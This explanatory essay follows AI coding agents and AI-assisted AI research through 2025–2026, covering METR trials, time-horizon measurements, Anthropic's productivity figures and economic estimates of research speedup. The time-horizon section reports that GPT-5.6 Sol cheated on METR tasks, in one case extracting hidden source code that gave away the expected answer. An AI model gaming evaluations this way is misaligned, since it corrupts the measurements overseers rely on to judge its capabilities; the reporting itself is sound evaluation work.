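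In another study, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. It asked about value as well as speed, because AI can make people much faster at work that barely matters. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour that would once have taken a week, but have little need for it. The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed, while the medians for value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR phrased the question.

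On one of those questions, the median respondent said that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and expected 2.5 a year later. These figures are self-reports. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. Seven people gave answers of ten times or more on at least two questions. METR could see the public output of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

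### What programmers noticed and what they missed

The trials complicate the explanation that people stayed calm because each gain was too small to notice. If that were so, people should have underestimated what AI was doing, but the programmers in early 2025 overestimated it, feeling a benefit before METR could measure one.

Still, they thought the benefit was about 20%, the kind of gain people expect from a good new tool. It wouldn't make anyone think of recursive self-improvement. And someone who already believes AI makes them faster may not pay much attention when it actually starts to.

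People who relied on the published evidence had a different problem, because a careful trial shows a change only after it has happened. The first trial came out in July 2025 and was the most careful study available for the rest of the year. A reader who trusted it in October would reasonably have thought that coding agents were overrated. But its data ended in June, and the follow-up did not appear until the next February. Time horizons were doubling every few months, so the tools changed a great deal in between.

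This delay, rather than the small size of the steps, could explain why no single step raised an alarm. Users' impressions of the latest tools were unreliable, and the good measurements everyone else relied on were of tools already out of date. Even a sudden jump in the autumn of 2025 would have taken months to show up in a trial.

### Google's figures and the 90% forecast

The heads of AI companies were meanwhile publishing much larger numbers. On an earnings call in October 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code. Fortune (2024) reported this as evidence that Google's spending on AI was paying off. The later figures went up quickly:

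| When | AI's share of new code at Google |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | more than 25% |
| April 2025 | about 30% |
| Fall 2025 | 50% |
| April 2026 | 75% |

The April 2025 figure comes from Kanchwala's *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (2026), and the last two come from Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). The share rose by less than one percentage point a month over the first six months, then by three to four points a month. Google passed the code threshold in the fall of 2025 or soon after.

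The figures probably also changed in meaning. The quarter of new code written by AI in 2024 probably included a lot of code completion, which leaves an engineer much more involved than agents do. In April 2026 Pichai said that the work had become "truly agentic", with engineers supervising agents. The percentages alone didn't show this change. In October 2026 he said that the share was no longer a useful measure and that Google now tracked productivity and quality (Fraga, 2026, *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz sentido no Google*).

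On March 10, 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he expected AI to be writing 90% of the code in three to six months, and that it might be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve (transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025).

Across the industry, the forecast was clearly wrong. The first deadline ran out in September 2025, around when Google reached 50%. Other estimates are lower:

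- EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) cites a survey by the software company Sonar, in which 1,149 technology professionals put the average share for 2025 at 42%. That includes code that AI only "significantly assisted".
- Dubach, in a blog post from March 2026, cites a measurement of 26.9% by the company DX, covering 4.2 million developers.

The forecast looks better if it is about Anthropic alone, but it was still early. AI's share of the company's code was above 80% in May 2026, fourteen months after the talk. In a later interview with Patel, Amodei said that AI had advanced about as expected, give or take "a year or two". By that standard the forecast held up fairly well, since it was early but right about the direction. But people tend to remember the date, and someone who saw September 2025 pass without AI writing 90% of the world's code had a fair reason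 to discount the next such claim, even though the figure was rising fast.

People also heard the forecast as a story about jobs. Amodei was answering a question about employment, and said programmers would still have to decide what an app should do and whether its design was secure. Fortune (2025) called the forecast a prediction that "could kill thousands of jobs in software development." Neither Amodei's answer nor Fortune's opening mentioned that the 90% would include the code used to build the next AI.

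A few minutes later, the host asked about DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that had recently released a strong model at a low reported cost. The host described "a fair degree of panic" in Washington and asked whether this had been a Sputnik moment, a reference to the Soviet satellite that alarmed the United States in 1957. Amodei replied that DeepSeek's costs were in line with the existing trend and "nothing unusual", but that it was significant that a Chinese company could now compete with the American leaders.

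DeepSeek doesn't fit the small-steps explanation well. Amodei described it as an ordinary step in reducing costs, but it still caused a panic. The step came from a rival country, which politicians were already used to worrying about. In the same conversation, the claim that AI would soon write nearly all code led to a joke about everyone being useless.

### Altman's case for a gentle arrival

In June 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in his essay *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, past which nothing can return, and a takeoff here is a period when AI progress speeds up sharply. He wrote that existing tools would help OpenAI build better AI, and called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", as distinct from an AI that rewrites its own code without people.

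In the essay, Altman comes close to giving the small-steps explanation himself, and he thinks the small steps are good news. He argued that people get used to each advance very quickly, going from amazement that AI can write a small program to asking when it will create a whole company. He thought living through the change would probably feel "impressive but manageable", since "the singularity happens bit by bit".

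Altman also wrote that exponential growth always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, although it is one smooth curve. If something doubles every year and stands at 1 today, it was 1/32 five years ago and will be 32 in five years. It grew by less than 1 over the past five years and will grow by 31 over the next five. In five years, if we rescale the curve so that the new level counts as 1, it will look the same as it does today. No point on the curve stands out, so waiting for a moment that feels different is a poor way to decide when to act.

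This helps explain why people might stay calm, but it gives them little reason to. A smooth rise in what AI can do is not evidence that people can control it at any given level. Gradual change does give people more time to find and fix problems, if they use it. Altman did say that the safety problems needed solving. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thanked Altman for publishing the essay but criticized its tone, saying Altman was trying to persuade readers that everything would be fine when "very clearly the default is for everything to be not fine."

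Some of Altman's evidence was also weak. He wrote in the essay that scientists had told him AI made them two or three times more productive. METR's first trial, published the following month, showed that such impressions can be far off.

Fortune (2025) reported that people on social media "hotly debated" the claim that AI had begun to improve itself, and added that new research suggested Altman might be right. The newsletter's introduction also mentioned Altman in a separate item about Meta offering $100 million signing bonuses to hire AI researchers. Altman had publicly described the whole change, including where it might lead, and his essay became one more item in the week's AI news. That counts against the small-steps explanation, at least for the people who read the essay, because they had been told about the entire change at once. They could also easily dismiss it, since Altman sells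 AI and had offered no measurement to settle the matter.

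## November 2025 to May 2026: the change that programmers noticed

In October 2025, four months after Altman's essay, Andrej Karpathy, who had worked at OpenAI and led AI at Tesla, said of AI agents, "They just don't work." He thought it would take about a decade to get them right. In November he still did about 80% of his coding by hand and left 20% to agents, but in December those proportions flipped. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* reports that he considered this the biggest change to how he worked in roughly two decades of programming.

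Karpathy gives the strongest testimony that AI coding took at least one large step. In a February post that Willison (2026) reproduced, he wrote that programming had changed "not gradually" but "specifically this last December". He added caveats, but thought that agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". As an example, he described a video analysis dashboard in plain English, and an agent built it in 30 minutes, solving the problems it ran into. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* quotes his estimate that three months earlier this would have taken him a whole weekend.

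He still found plenty wrong with the agents. They built on false assumptions without checking them, and they sometimes wrote 1,000 lines where 100 would do. He advised people to "watch them like a hawk" on code that mattered. But he didn't want to go back to coding by hand.

### When the change happened

Other programmers also remember a change, though they date it slightly differently. Fowler (2026), in *November Inflection*, dates it to November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. He also dates OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to that month, but it came out in December. He adds that the Christmas break gave busy people a couple of weeks to try the new models.

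The holiday could make a gradual change look sudden, because someone who last tried an agent in the summer and tried again at Christmas would have seen several months of progress at once. This can't be the whole explanation for Karpathy, since he was already using agents for a fifth of his work in November.

Fowler also quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who described models getting "incrementally better in a way that tips across an invisible capability line". On this account, an ordinary improvement in the model makes many harder problems solvable at once.

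Adam Tornhill, another programmer whom Fowler quotes, wrote his last line of code by hand sometime in late 2025, after almost four decades of programming. "I wasn't aware of it at the time," he wrote. If one release had obviously made hand-written code pointless, he would probably remember which one. His remark doesn't prove that the step was small, though, because people rarely know that they are doing something for the last time.

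Measurements from the time didn't show a break. In November 2025 METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and judged it an on-trend, incremental improvement. Opus 4.5 came out a few days later. Programmers did notice a jump, but mostly after weeks or months of working with the new models. Karpathy wrote about it in January and February 2026, and Fowler in May. By then there was no recent event to react to.

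### How agents work without supervision

Memories of a turning point are weak evidence, so it helps to compare successive models on the same project. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had been testing every model in the Claude 4 series by asking it to write a C compiler, a program that translates the programming language C into instructions a processor can run.

The earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 was the first to produce one that passed large test suites, but that compiler couldn't compile any big real project. In early 2026, Opus 4.6 produced a compiler that could build the Linux operating system. Carlini wrote in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that Opus 4.5 was the first "to cross a threshold", which supports the programmers who date the change to November. But Opus 4.6 crossed another threshold on the same project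 less than three months later, so which release looks like the big step depends partly on how hard the task is.

The Opus 4.6 version ran for two weeks with 16 agents and no person actively directing them. An ordinary coding agent eventually stops and waits for someone to answer a question or give it more work. Carlini's setup removed the need for that person in several ways:

1. **A loop.** A short script starts a Claude session with written instructions to break the problem into small pieces, decide what to do next and keep going. When the session ends, the script starts a new one.
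2. **Saved notes.** A new session has no memory of earlier ones. The agents therefore keep files in the project that record its status, the remaining tasks and the fixes that failed, and each new session has those files to work from.
3. **Task locks.** Before starting a job, an agent adds a small file such as `parse_if_statement.txt` to a shared folder. If two agents claim the same job, the version-control software accepts only one claim, and the other agent has to choose something else.
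4. **Merging.** Each agent works on its own copy of the code. When it finishes, it combines its changes with everyone else's, uploads the result and deletes its lock.
5. **Automatic tests.** The tests tell an agent whether the job is done and whether it has broken anything that used to work.

No agent was in charge of the others. Each usually picked whatever problem seemed most obvious to work on next. Carlini gave some agents special roles, such as removing duplicate code, writing documentation or criticizing the design.

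He put most of his own effort into the tests and the rest of the environment. If a test is wrong, an agent will solve the wrong problem. He kept the test output to a few lines, because long logs add to the text the model has to read. Claude can't tell time and would spend hours running tests, so he added a fast option that ran only 1% or 10% of them. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added stricter checks on each change.

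When there are hundreds of separate failing tests, 16 agents can fix 16 things at once. But building the kernel, the core of Linux, is one large job, so every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. Carlini got around this with GCC, an established C compiler. His test program compiled a random majority of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the bug was not in the files compiled by Claude's compiler. If it failed, the program could switch some of those files to GCC and try again until it found which ones caused the failure. Each agent could then work on a different bug.

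### What the compiler cost and what it couldn't do

The agents used nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000 of computing to produce a compiler of about 100,000 lines, which is around $10 a session or 20 cents a line. They generated 140 million tokens, about 1,400 for every line in the finished compiler. A line of code is usually about a dozen tokens, so nearly everything the agents wrote was reasoning, commands, notes or code that they later replaced.

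The compiler could build a working Linux for three families of processors, and it passed 99% of most of the standard compiler tests. It could also compile the video game Doom, and the game ran. Its limits were serious, though:

- Its output ran more slowly than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimizations turned off.
- It had no reliable assembler or linker of its own, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program.
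- It couldn't produce the small piece of 16-bit code that starts Linux on x86 processors, because its version came to over 60 kilobytes and Linux allows 32. It called GCC for that part.

Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but didn't fully succeed, because fixes and new features often broke something else. Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler tools and the Swift language, reviewed the code. According to Willison (2026), Lattner was generally impressed and concluded that design and stewardship matter more when AI automates implementation.

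A compiler is a favorable test for unattended agents because C has a detailed specification and large test suites, and GCC can supply a known good answer. Most software has none of these. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found the same pattern inside AI companies in early 2026. Agents finished projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, but were much weaker at work that needed strategic judgment. Building better AI includes work that is easy to check, such as making training code run faster, and work that is not, such as choosing a research direction.

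The project left Carlini excited and uneasy. He hadn't expected it to be "anywhere near possible so early in 2026". He had once tested companies' software for security holes, and his main concern was that programmers would release code nobody had personally checked. That worry is sensible, but it is separate from the worry that AI will build its successor.

### Testing for a step with time horizons

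If agents took a sudden leap in late 2025, it should show up in METR's time horizons. To calculate one, METR fits a curve to a model's results on many tasks:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, and *α* and *β* are numbers chosen to fit the model's results. The left side is the logarithm of the odds. At *p* = 50% the odds are 1 and their logarithm is zero, so the 50% horizon is the task length where log₂ *t* = *α*/*β*. METR also calculates an 80% horizon, where the odds are 4 to 1.

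Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these values from METR's data file, as it stood in October 2026:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon (95% range) | 80% horizon (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
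| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

In early 2024 the best models were at about 4 minutes. METR (2026) put Claude Sonnet 3.7, from February 2025, at 60 minutes in its January 2026 update, with a range of 32 to 106. Anthropic's figure of an hour and a half for the model is within that range.

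The doubling time is the time elapsed divided by the number of doublings. The rise from 4 minutes to an hour was 15-fold, or 3.9 doublings, in about a year, so each doubling took roughly three months. The rise from an hour to Opus 4.6's 12 hours was another 3.6 doublings in a year, or 3.3 months each. METR's fit to all the leading models since 2023 gives a doubling time of 129 days, a little over four months, with a range of 104 to 158 days.

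Opus 4.5, the model that Fowler singles out, was slightly below the trend in METR's estimates, though well within the margin of error. METR's January estimates gave GPT-5, released in August 2025, a time horizon of 3.6 hours. METR estimated at the time that the horizon doubled every 4.3 months, so a model released three and a half months after GPT-5 should have reached about 6.3 hours. Opus 4.5 scored 5.3 hours in the same batch of estimates, and 4.9 after a later correction.

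Anyone who cared about reliability would have been even less impressed. METR first estimated Opus 4.5's 80% horizon at only 27 minutes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* noted that this was about the same as for older models.

The chart of the 50% horizon shows no jump at the point when programmers remember a change. Its largest jump that winter came in February with Opus 4.6, which METR measured at 12 hours, compared with the roughly 7 predicted by the trend from Opus 4.5. Yet an experienced user could hardly tell the new model from its predecessor. Willison (2026) had tried Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex in advance, and on the day Opus 4.6 was released he was having trouble finding tasks that the new models could do and their predecessors couldn't.

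Part of the Opus 4.6 jump may be noise. The model's estimate ranges from 5 to 61 hours, and two strong models from the following weeks scored about half as high. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts its 80% horizon on or slightly below the trend.

Mythos Preview is a better candidate for a real step. Its 80% horizon was 3.1 hours, while the trend from Opus 4.6 predicted about 1.6, at the bottom of the measurement's error range. Before METR measured it, Todd expected around 6 hours if Mythos was as far ahead as Anthropic's index of benchmarks suggested. The result was about half that. He thought the most likely explanations for a jump were chance or an unusually large training run, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use. He couldn't rule out that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research, but he doubted that the effect was large enough. But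 Mythos came four months after the change that Karpathy described.

### How far to trust the chart

The chart shows the overall trend well but single steps poorly. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

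METR's measurements are least reliable for long tasks. In January it had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. Only five of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR therefore describes the Mythos result as "at least 16 hours".

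Doubling the time horizon is also harder on some parts of the scale than on others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard each task was for AI and compared this with how long it took people. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. They concluded that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

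This makes the fast climb of 2024 less impressive than it looks, because most of it was through the easy stretch, while the progress from 2025 onward was through the hard one. People might therefore have been right to feel that the later progress mattered more, even though the line was straight.

The line may also have become steeper. METR's original estimate for 2019 to 2025 was a doubling every seven months. The January update shortened this to 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's later estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic uses March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline. A change of pace around October would fit the programmers' memories fairly well. But such a change is hard to notice as it happens, because the new line starts at the same point as the old one and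 takes months to separate from it.

Even people who followed the chart closely underestimated how fast the horizon would grow. On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, predicted that the best 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, and gave a 20% chance that it would be below 15 hours. By early March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) already considered her software forecasts much too conservative.

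More recent models are harder still to place. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. Its horizon depends on how one counts the cheating:

| How METR counts the cheating | 50% horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
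| Left out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can measure |

METR considered none of these numbers robust. In November it published results on longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities needed for AI research were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. Some of them were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but judgment lagged behind. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

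### How steady progress can feel sudden

Suppose a job takes 100 steps, and one uncorrected mistake at any step ruins it. If an agent gets each step right with probability *q*, independently of the others, it finishes the job with probability *q*¹⁰⁰. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 20 steps in a row only 36% of the time, and 100 steps less than 1% of the time.

Now suppose the job takes a programmer eight hours by hand. Giving it to an agent takes three hours, for describing the job and checking the result, and if the agent fails the programmer does the whole thing by hand after all. The expected time is then 3 + 8 × (chance of failure) hours. Each row of this table halves the error rate of the row above:

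| Errors per step | Steps the agent completes half the time | Chance of finishing 100 steps | Expected hours with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 17 | 2% | 10.9 |
| 2% | 34 | 13% | 9.9 |
| 1% | 69 | 37% | 8.1 |
| 0.5% | 138 | 61% | 6.2 |
| 0.25% | 277 | 78% | 4.8 |

The second column doubles with each row, like METR's trend, and no row stands out. But the programmer should do the job by hand in the first three rows and hand it over to the agent in the last two. The first two halvings of the error rate don't change how the programmer should work, because even in the third row the agent just fails to break even. The next halving is no bigger than the others, but it makes every job of this kind worth handing over, so to the programmer it seems that agents have suddenly started to work.

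Better tests can have the same effect as a better model. If tests catch nine out of ten mistakes and the agent fixes those, an agent with a 5% error rate performs like one with 0.5%, and its chance of finishing 100 steps goes from under 1% to 61%. This is why Carlini spent so much time on tests.

Real agents don't behave quite like this. METR found that on tasks of about 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So its chance of failing varied from task to task, even among tasks of similar length. In METR's data, success rates also fall more gradually with task length than the calculation implies. With independent errors, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, but for Opus 4.5 it was a sixth. Success rates should therefore rise more gradually as models improve.

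Programmers have tasks of many lengths, which would become worth handing to AI at different times, so the change should be spread over more than one release. Much of it could still arrive within a few weeks if many of a programmer's tasks are similarly difficult, or if people reconsider their habits only occasionally, such as over Christmas.

A sudden change in usefulness could also make AI's contribution to AI research jump, even if the models improve steadily. Someone watching only the time horizons would get no warning. The small-steps explanation fits this period poorly, at least for programmers, because they experienced a large step and most of them changed how they worked in response.

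### The reactions of early 2026

Karpathy guessed in January that at least 10% of engineers were going through the same change he was, but that only a few percent of the general public were aware of it. If he was right, the people who had noticed the change were mostly those who benefited from it.

Investors did react in early February, when shares in software companies fell sharply after Anthropic released add-ons that let its Claude Cowork agent do legal, sales and other office work. They feared that customers would use agents instead of paying for specialized software. Their alarm was about markets and, indirectly, jobs. A trader who sold shares in a legal-software company was betting on who would earn money from AI, and didn't need a view on whether AI would build its own successor.

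METR's chart also became news that month. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described a tech world that followed each update closely, and reported that the latest one had turned the mood "from feverish to panicked". This alarm gives some support to the small-steps explanation, because the chart showed people years of small steps at once. According to Nguyen and Fithian, the chart helped to start the campaign for slowing AI down, whose supporters included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders, but they presume it also convinced many people that investments in AI would bring returns.

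On February 5, OpenAI announced GPT-5.3-Codex, which it called its first model that was "instrumental in creating itself". OpenAI's engineers had used early versions to debug the model's training, manage its deployment and interpret its test results. This is the partial form of recursive self-improvement, since people still ran the project and decided what to build. The company gave no measurement of the time saved, so the statement doesn't establish that it had passed the speed-up threshold. Even in June, METR did not believe that the later GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research.

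This announcement had a good chance of raising an alarm, if any company's announcement could, because the model's maker said publicly that AI had helped build AI. But it said so in a product launch, as a selling point. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 the same day, and Willison wrote of the two models that he was "finding it hard to find a good angle to write about them".

A few days later Matt Shumer, who runs an AI start-up, published an essay called *Something Big Is Happening*, which got tens of millions of views on X. He compared the moment to February 2020, when a few people were talking about a virus and most others thought they were overreacting. He wrote that he could describe a piece of software, leave his computer for hours and come back to find it finished. The essay came closer to an alarm than anything else that winter, because Shumer was telling friends and family outside the industry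 that people inside it were already worried.

In his essay, Shumer quoted OpenAI's statement about GPT-5.3-Codex and explained how AI that helps build better AI could lead to an intelligence explosion. But he used this mainly to argue that other professions would change sooner than people expected. He advised readers to start using the best models seriously, build up savings and rethink which careers to recommend to their children. Readers who followed this advice would have been better prepared to lose a job, but would still have had little idea what anyone should do about AI that builds AI.

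## June to November 2026: AI companies measure how much AI speeds up their work

OpenAI gave no figure for the time saved when it announced in February that one of its models had helped create itself. In June Anthropic published figures about its engineers and researchers. Over the next five months Anthropic and METR tried to work out whether the company's pace of progress had doubled, because a doubling caused largely by AI is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy.

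### What Anthropic disclosed in June

The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. On Anthropic's chart, the rise begins in 2025 with agents that could run code and steepens in 2026, when models began to work alone for longer stretches.

According to Kwa, code per person was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. It more than doubled in the first quarter of 2026, during the same winter in which Karpathy and other programmers decided that agents had started to work. Anyone watching this chart at the time would have seen a large step, but people outside the company didn't see it until June.

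Anthropic called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. The company's figure for AI's share of merged code, more than 80%, is more conservative, because its system for tracing who wrote each line misses some of Claude's work and the lines not credited to Claude include files that other software generated. Anthropic's leaders had publicly put the share at 90% or more, but they also counted scripts and experimental code.

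To check the quality of the work, Anthropic had a Claude model review its engineers' sessions with Claude Code and count those that clearly succeeded without corrections. On the most open-ended problems, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the success rate rose from about 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computers, and in about two hours Claude found the obscure debugging setting responsible and confirmed a fix. Anthropic says this would normally take two to three days.

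These percentages deserve some caution. A Claude model was grading other Claude models, and engineers may hand over different tasks as the models improve.

One of Anthropic's tests stays the same from release to release. Each model gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. The size of the speedup depends on how slow the starting code was, so real training runs did not become 52 times faster. But the comparison between models is fair, and it shows very fast improvement on a narrow part of AI research where progress is easy to check.

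### The test of research judgment

People at Anthropic still choose what to work on, so the company also tried to measure judgment. It picked 129 moments from Claude Code sessions between January and March 2026 where a researcher had taken a detour. It showed several Claude models only the work from before the detour and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the AI or the researcher had made the better choice. Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% of the time.

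Anthropic had picked these moments because the researcher's choice had room for improvement, and this selection favors the models. As a check, Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments where the researcher's next move was strong. The judge preferred the models' suggestions in only about 20% of those cases.

Suppose Mythos Preview made every such decision for a researcher, and its choice was better 64% of the time when the researcher would have chosen badly and 20% of the time when the researcher would have chosen well. Its choices would be better more than half the time overall only if over two-thirds of the researcher's own choices were bad. Researchers who choose badly less often than that should still rely mostly on their own judgment.

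The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative because both models were tested on the same 129 moments. But with so few moments, chance could move either figure by eight or nine percentage points, so the true improvement could be much smaller or larger than 13 points.

Anthropic also polled 130 people on its research teams in March. The median respondent estimated that they could produce about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude dashboards and other extras that people build only because AI makes them easy to build. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower.

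Others were much more doubtful. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a true fourfold gain would mean AI helped Anthropic as much as if every technical employee could do four hours' work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. The author considered a gain of that size very unlikely. In May, METR had also found that a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report was weak evidence, partly because of its sample size and how its questions were framed.

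### Why eight times the code is not eight times the research

Amdahl's law gives a first idea of how much faster coding speeds up a whole job. Suppose coding takes up a fraction *p* of the time, AI makes it *s* times faster, and everything else takes as long as before. A job that used to take one week now takes 1 − *p* weeks for everything else, plus *p*/*s* weeks for the coding. Dividing the old time by the new gives the overall speedup:

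1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

The result depends heavily on how much of the job was coding in the first place:

| Coding's share of the work | Speedup if coding is 8 times faster | Speedup if coding is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 75% | 2.9 | 4 |
| 90% | 4.7 | 10 |

In the top row, going from coding eight times faster to coding instantly makes almost no difference, because coding has already stopped limiting how fast people work.

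But Anthropic measured how much code its engineers merged, not how fast they coded. Amdahl's law assumes that each project needs the same mix of work as before. If coding used to be half the work, an engineer who codes eight times as fast would finish about 1.8 times as many projects and write about 1.8 times as much code. Even instant coding would only double it. An eightfold rise in code would then mean the mix has changed, and engineers now write far more code for each hour of other work.

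Some of that extra code is probably valuable, such as tests that nobody had time to write before. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer overseeing it estimated that a person would have needed four years. Other code is barely useful. Kwa mentions a colleague's tool at METR that diagrams how all the tasks in a project depend on each other.

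### Kwa's estimate of research output

To estimate what the extra code was worth, Kwa used a standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas production function. It combines the amount of code, *C*, and the amount of everything else, *N*, into research output, *R*:

*R* = *C*ᵝ × *N*¹⁻ᵝ

The exponent *β* is the share of a researcher's time that went into coding before AI. Kwa set it at one half, roughly the median of what people found reasonable when asked. If *N* stays the same, each doubling of *C* raises research output by about 41%. When *C* rises eightfold, output is multiplied by the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

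This formula assumes that code can replace other kinds of research work to a moderate degree. A researcher might, for example, write a script that tries a hundred settings instead of thinking hard about which one to use. Nobody knows how far this works in AI research, so Kwa tried a range of assumptions. In this table, a low σ means that code is a poor substitute for other work, and a high σ means that it is a good one:

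| σ | Coding speed, compared with before AI | Share of time now spent coding | Research output, compared with before AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 times |

The estimates are close together because every row is based on the same eightfold increase in code. If code is a poor substitute for other work, people have little reason to write that much unless coding has become extremely fast, which also leaves them plenty of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, people spend nearly all their time on it, so a much smaller gain in speed is enough. The closeness of the estimates is partly luck, since these two effects cancel almost exactly when code output rises about 7.4-fold.

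The estimate depends more on other assumptions. If coding had been only 30% of the work, the Cobb-Douglas formula would give 1.9 instead of 2.8. AI may also speed up routine code more than important code, and when Kwa allowed for this, plausible estimates fell to between 2.3 and 2.7.

AI also tends to use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, ten programmers did some tasks with AI and some without. They added roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use it, though the true figure could be as low as 1.2 or as high as 2.6. Dividing the eightfold rise in code by 1.8 leaves a 4.4-fold rise, which lowers Kwa's estimate to about two. If half of the remaining code were nearly worthless, the rise would be 2.2-fold and the Cobb-Douglas formula would give only 1.5.

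Kwa doubts that wordiness explains that much. AI was already writing most of the code at Anthropic in late 2025, and the newer models didn't seem much wordier, so most of the later rise, from 2.5 to 8 times the old level, should be real. The calculation also leaves out AI's help with reading, planning or analysis. Kwa's central estimate was that coding agents alone had made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive.

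That guess is reasonable but rough, because it starts from a single number that covers everyone who contributes code at Anthropic, including people who work on its products. Releasing an app feature faster would raise that number without speeding up AI research.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so making them 2.5 times as productive won't necessarily make a company progress 2.5 times as fast. Kwa used a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which research speed is proportional to labor times computing power, with an exponent of 0.55 on labor and 0.45 on computing power. If computing power stayed the same, researchers who were 2.8 times as productive would speed up research by a factor of only about 1.8. Doubling the speed would require them to be 3.5 times as productive.

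This could explain why Anthropic's own estimate was lower. In April it had written that AI was "well short" of causing a sustained doubling of the company's overall pace. Kwa's estimate measures something different, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's.

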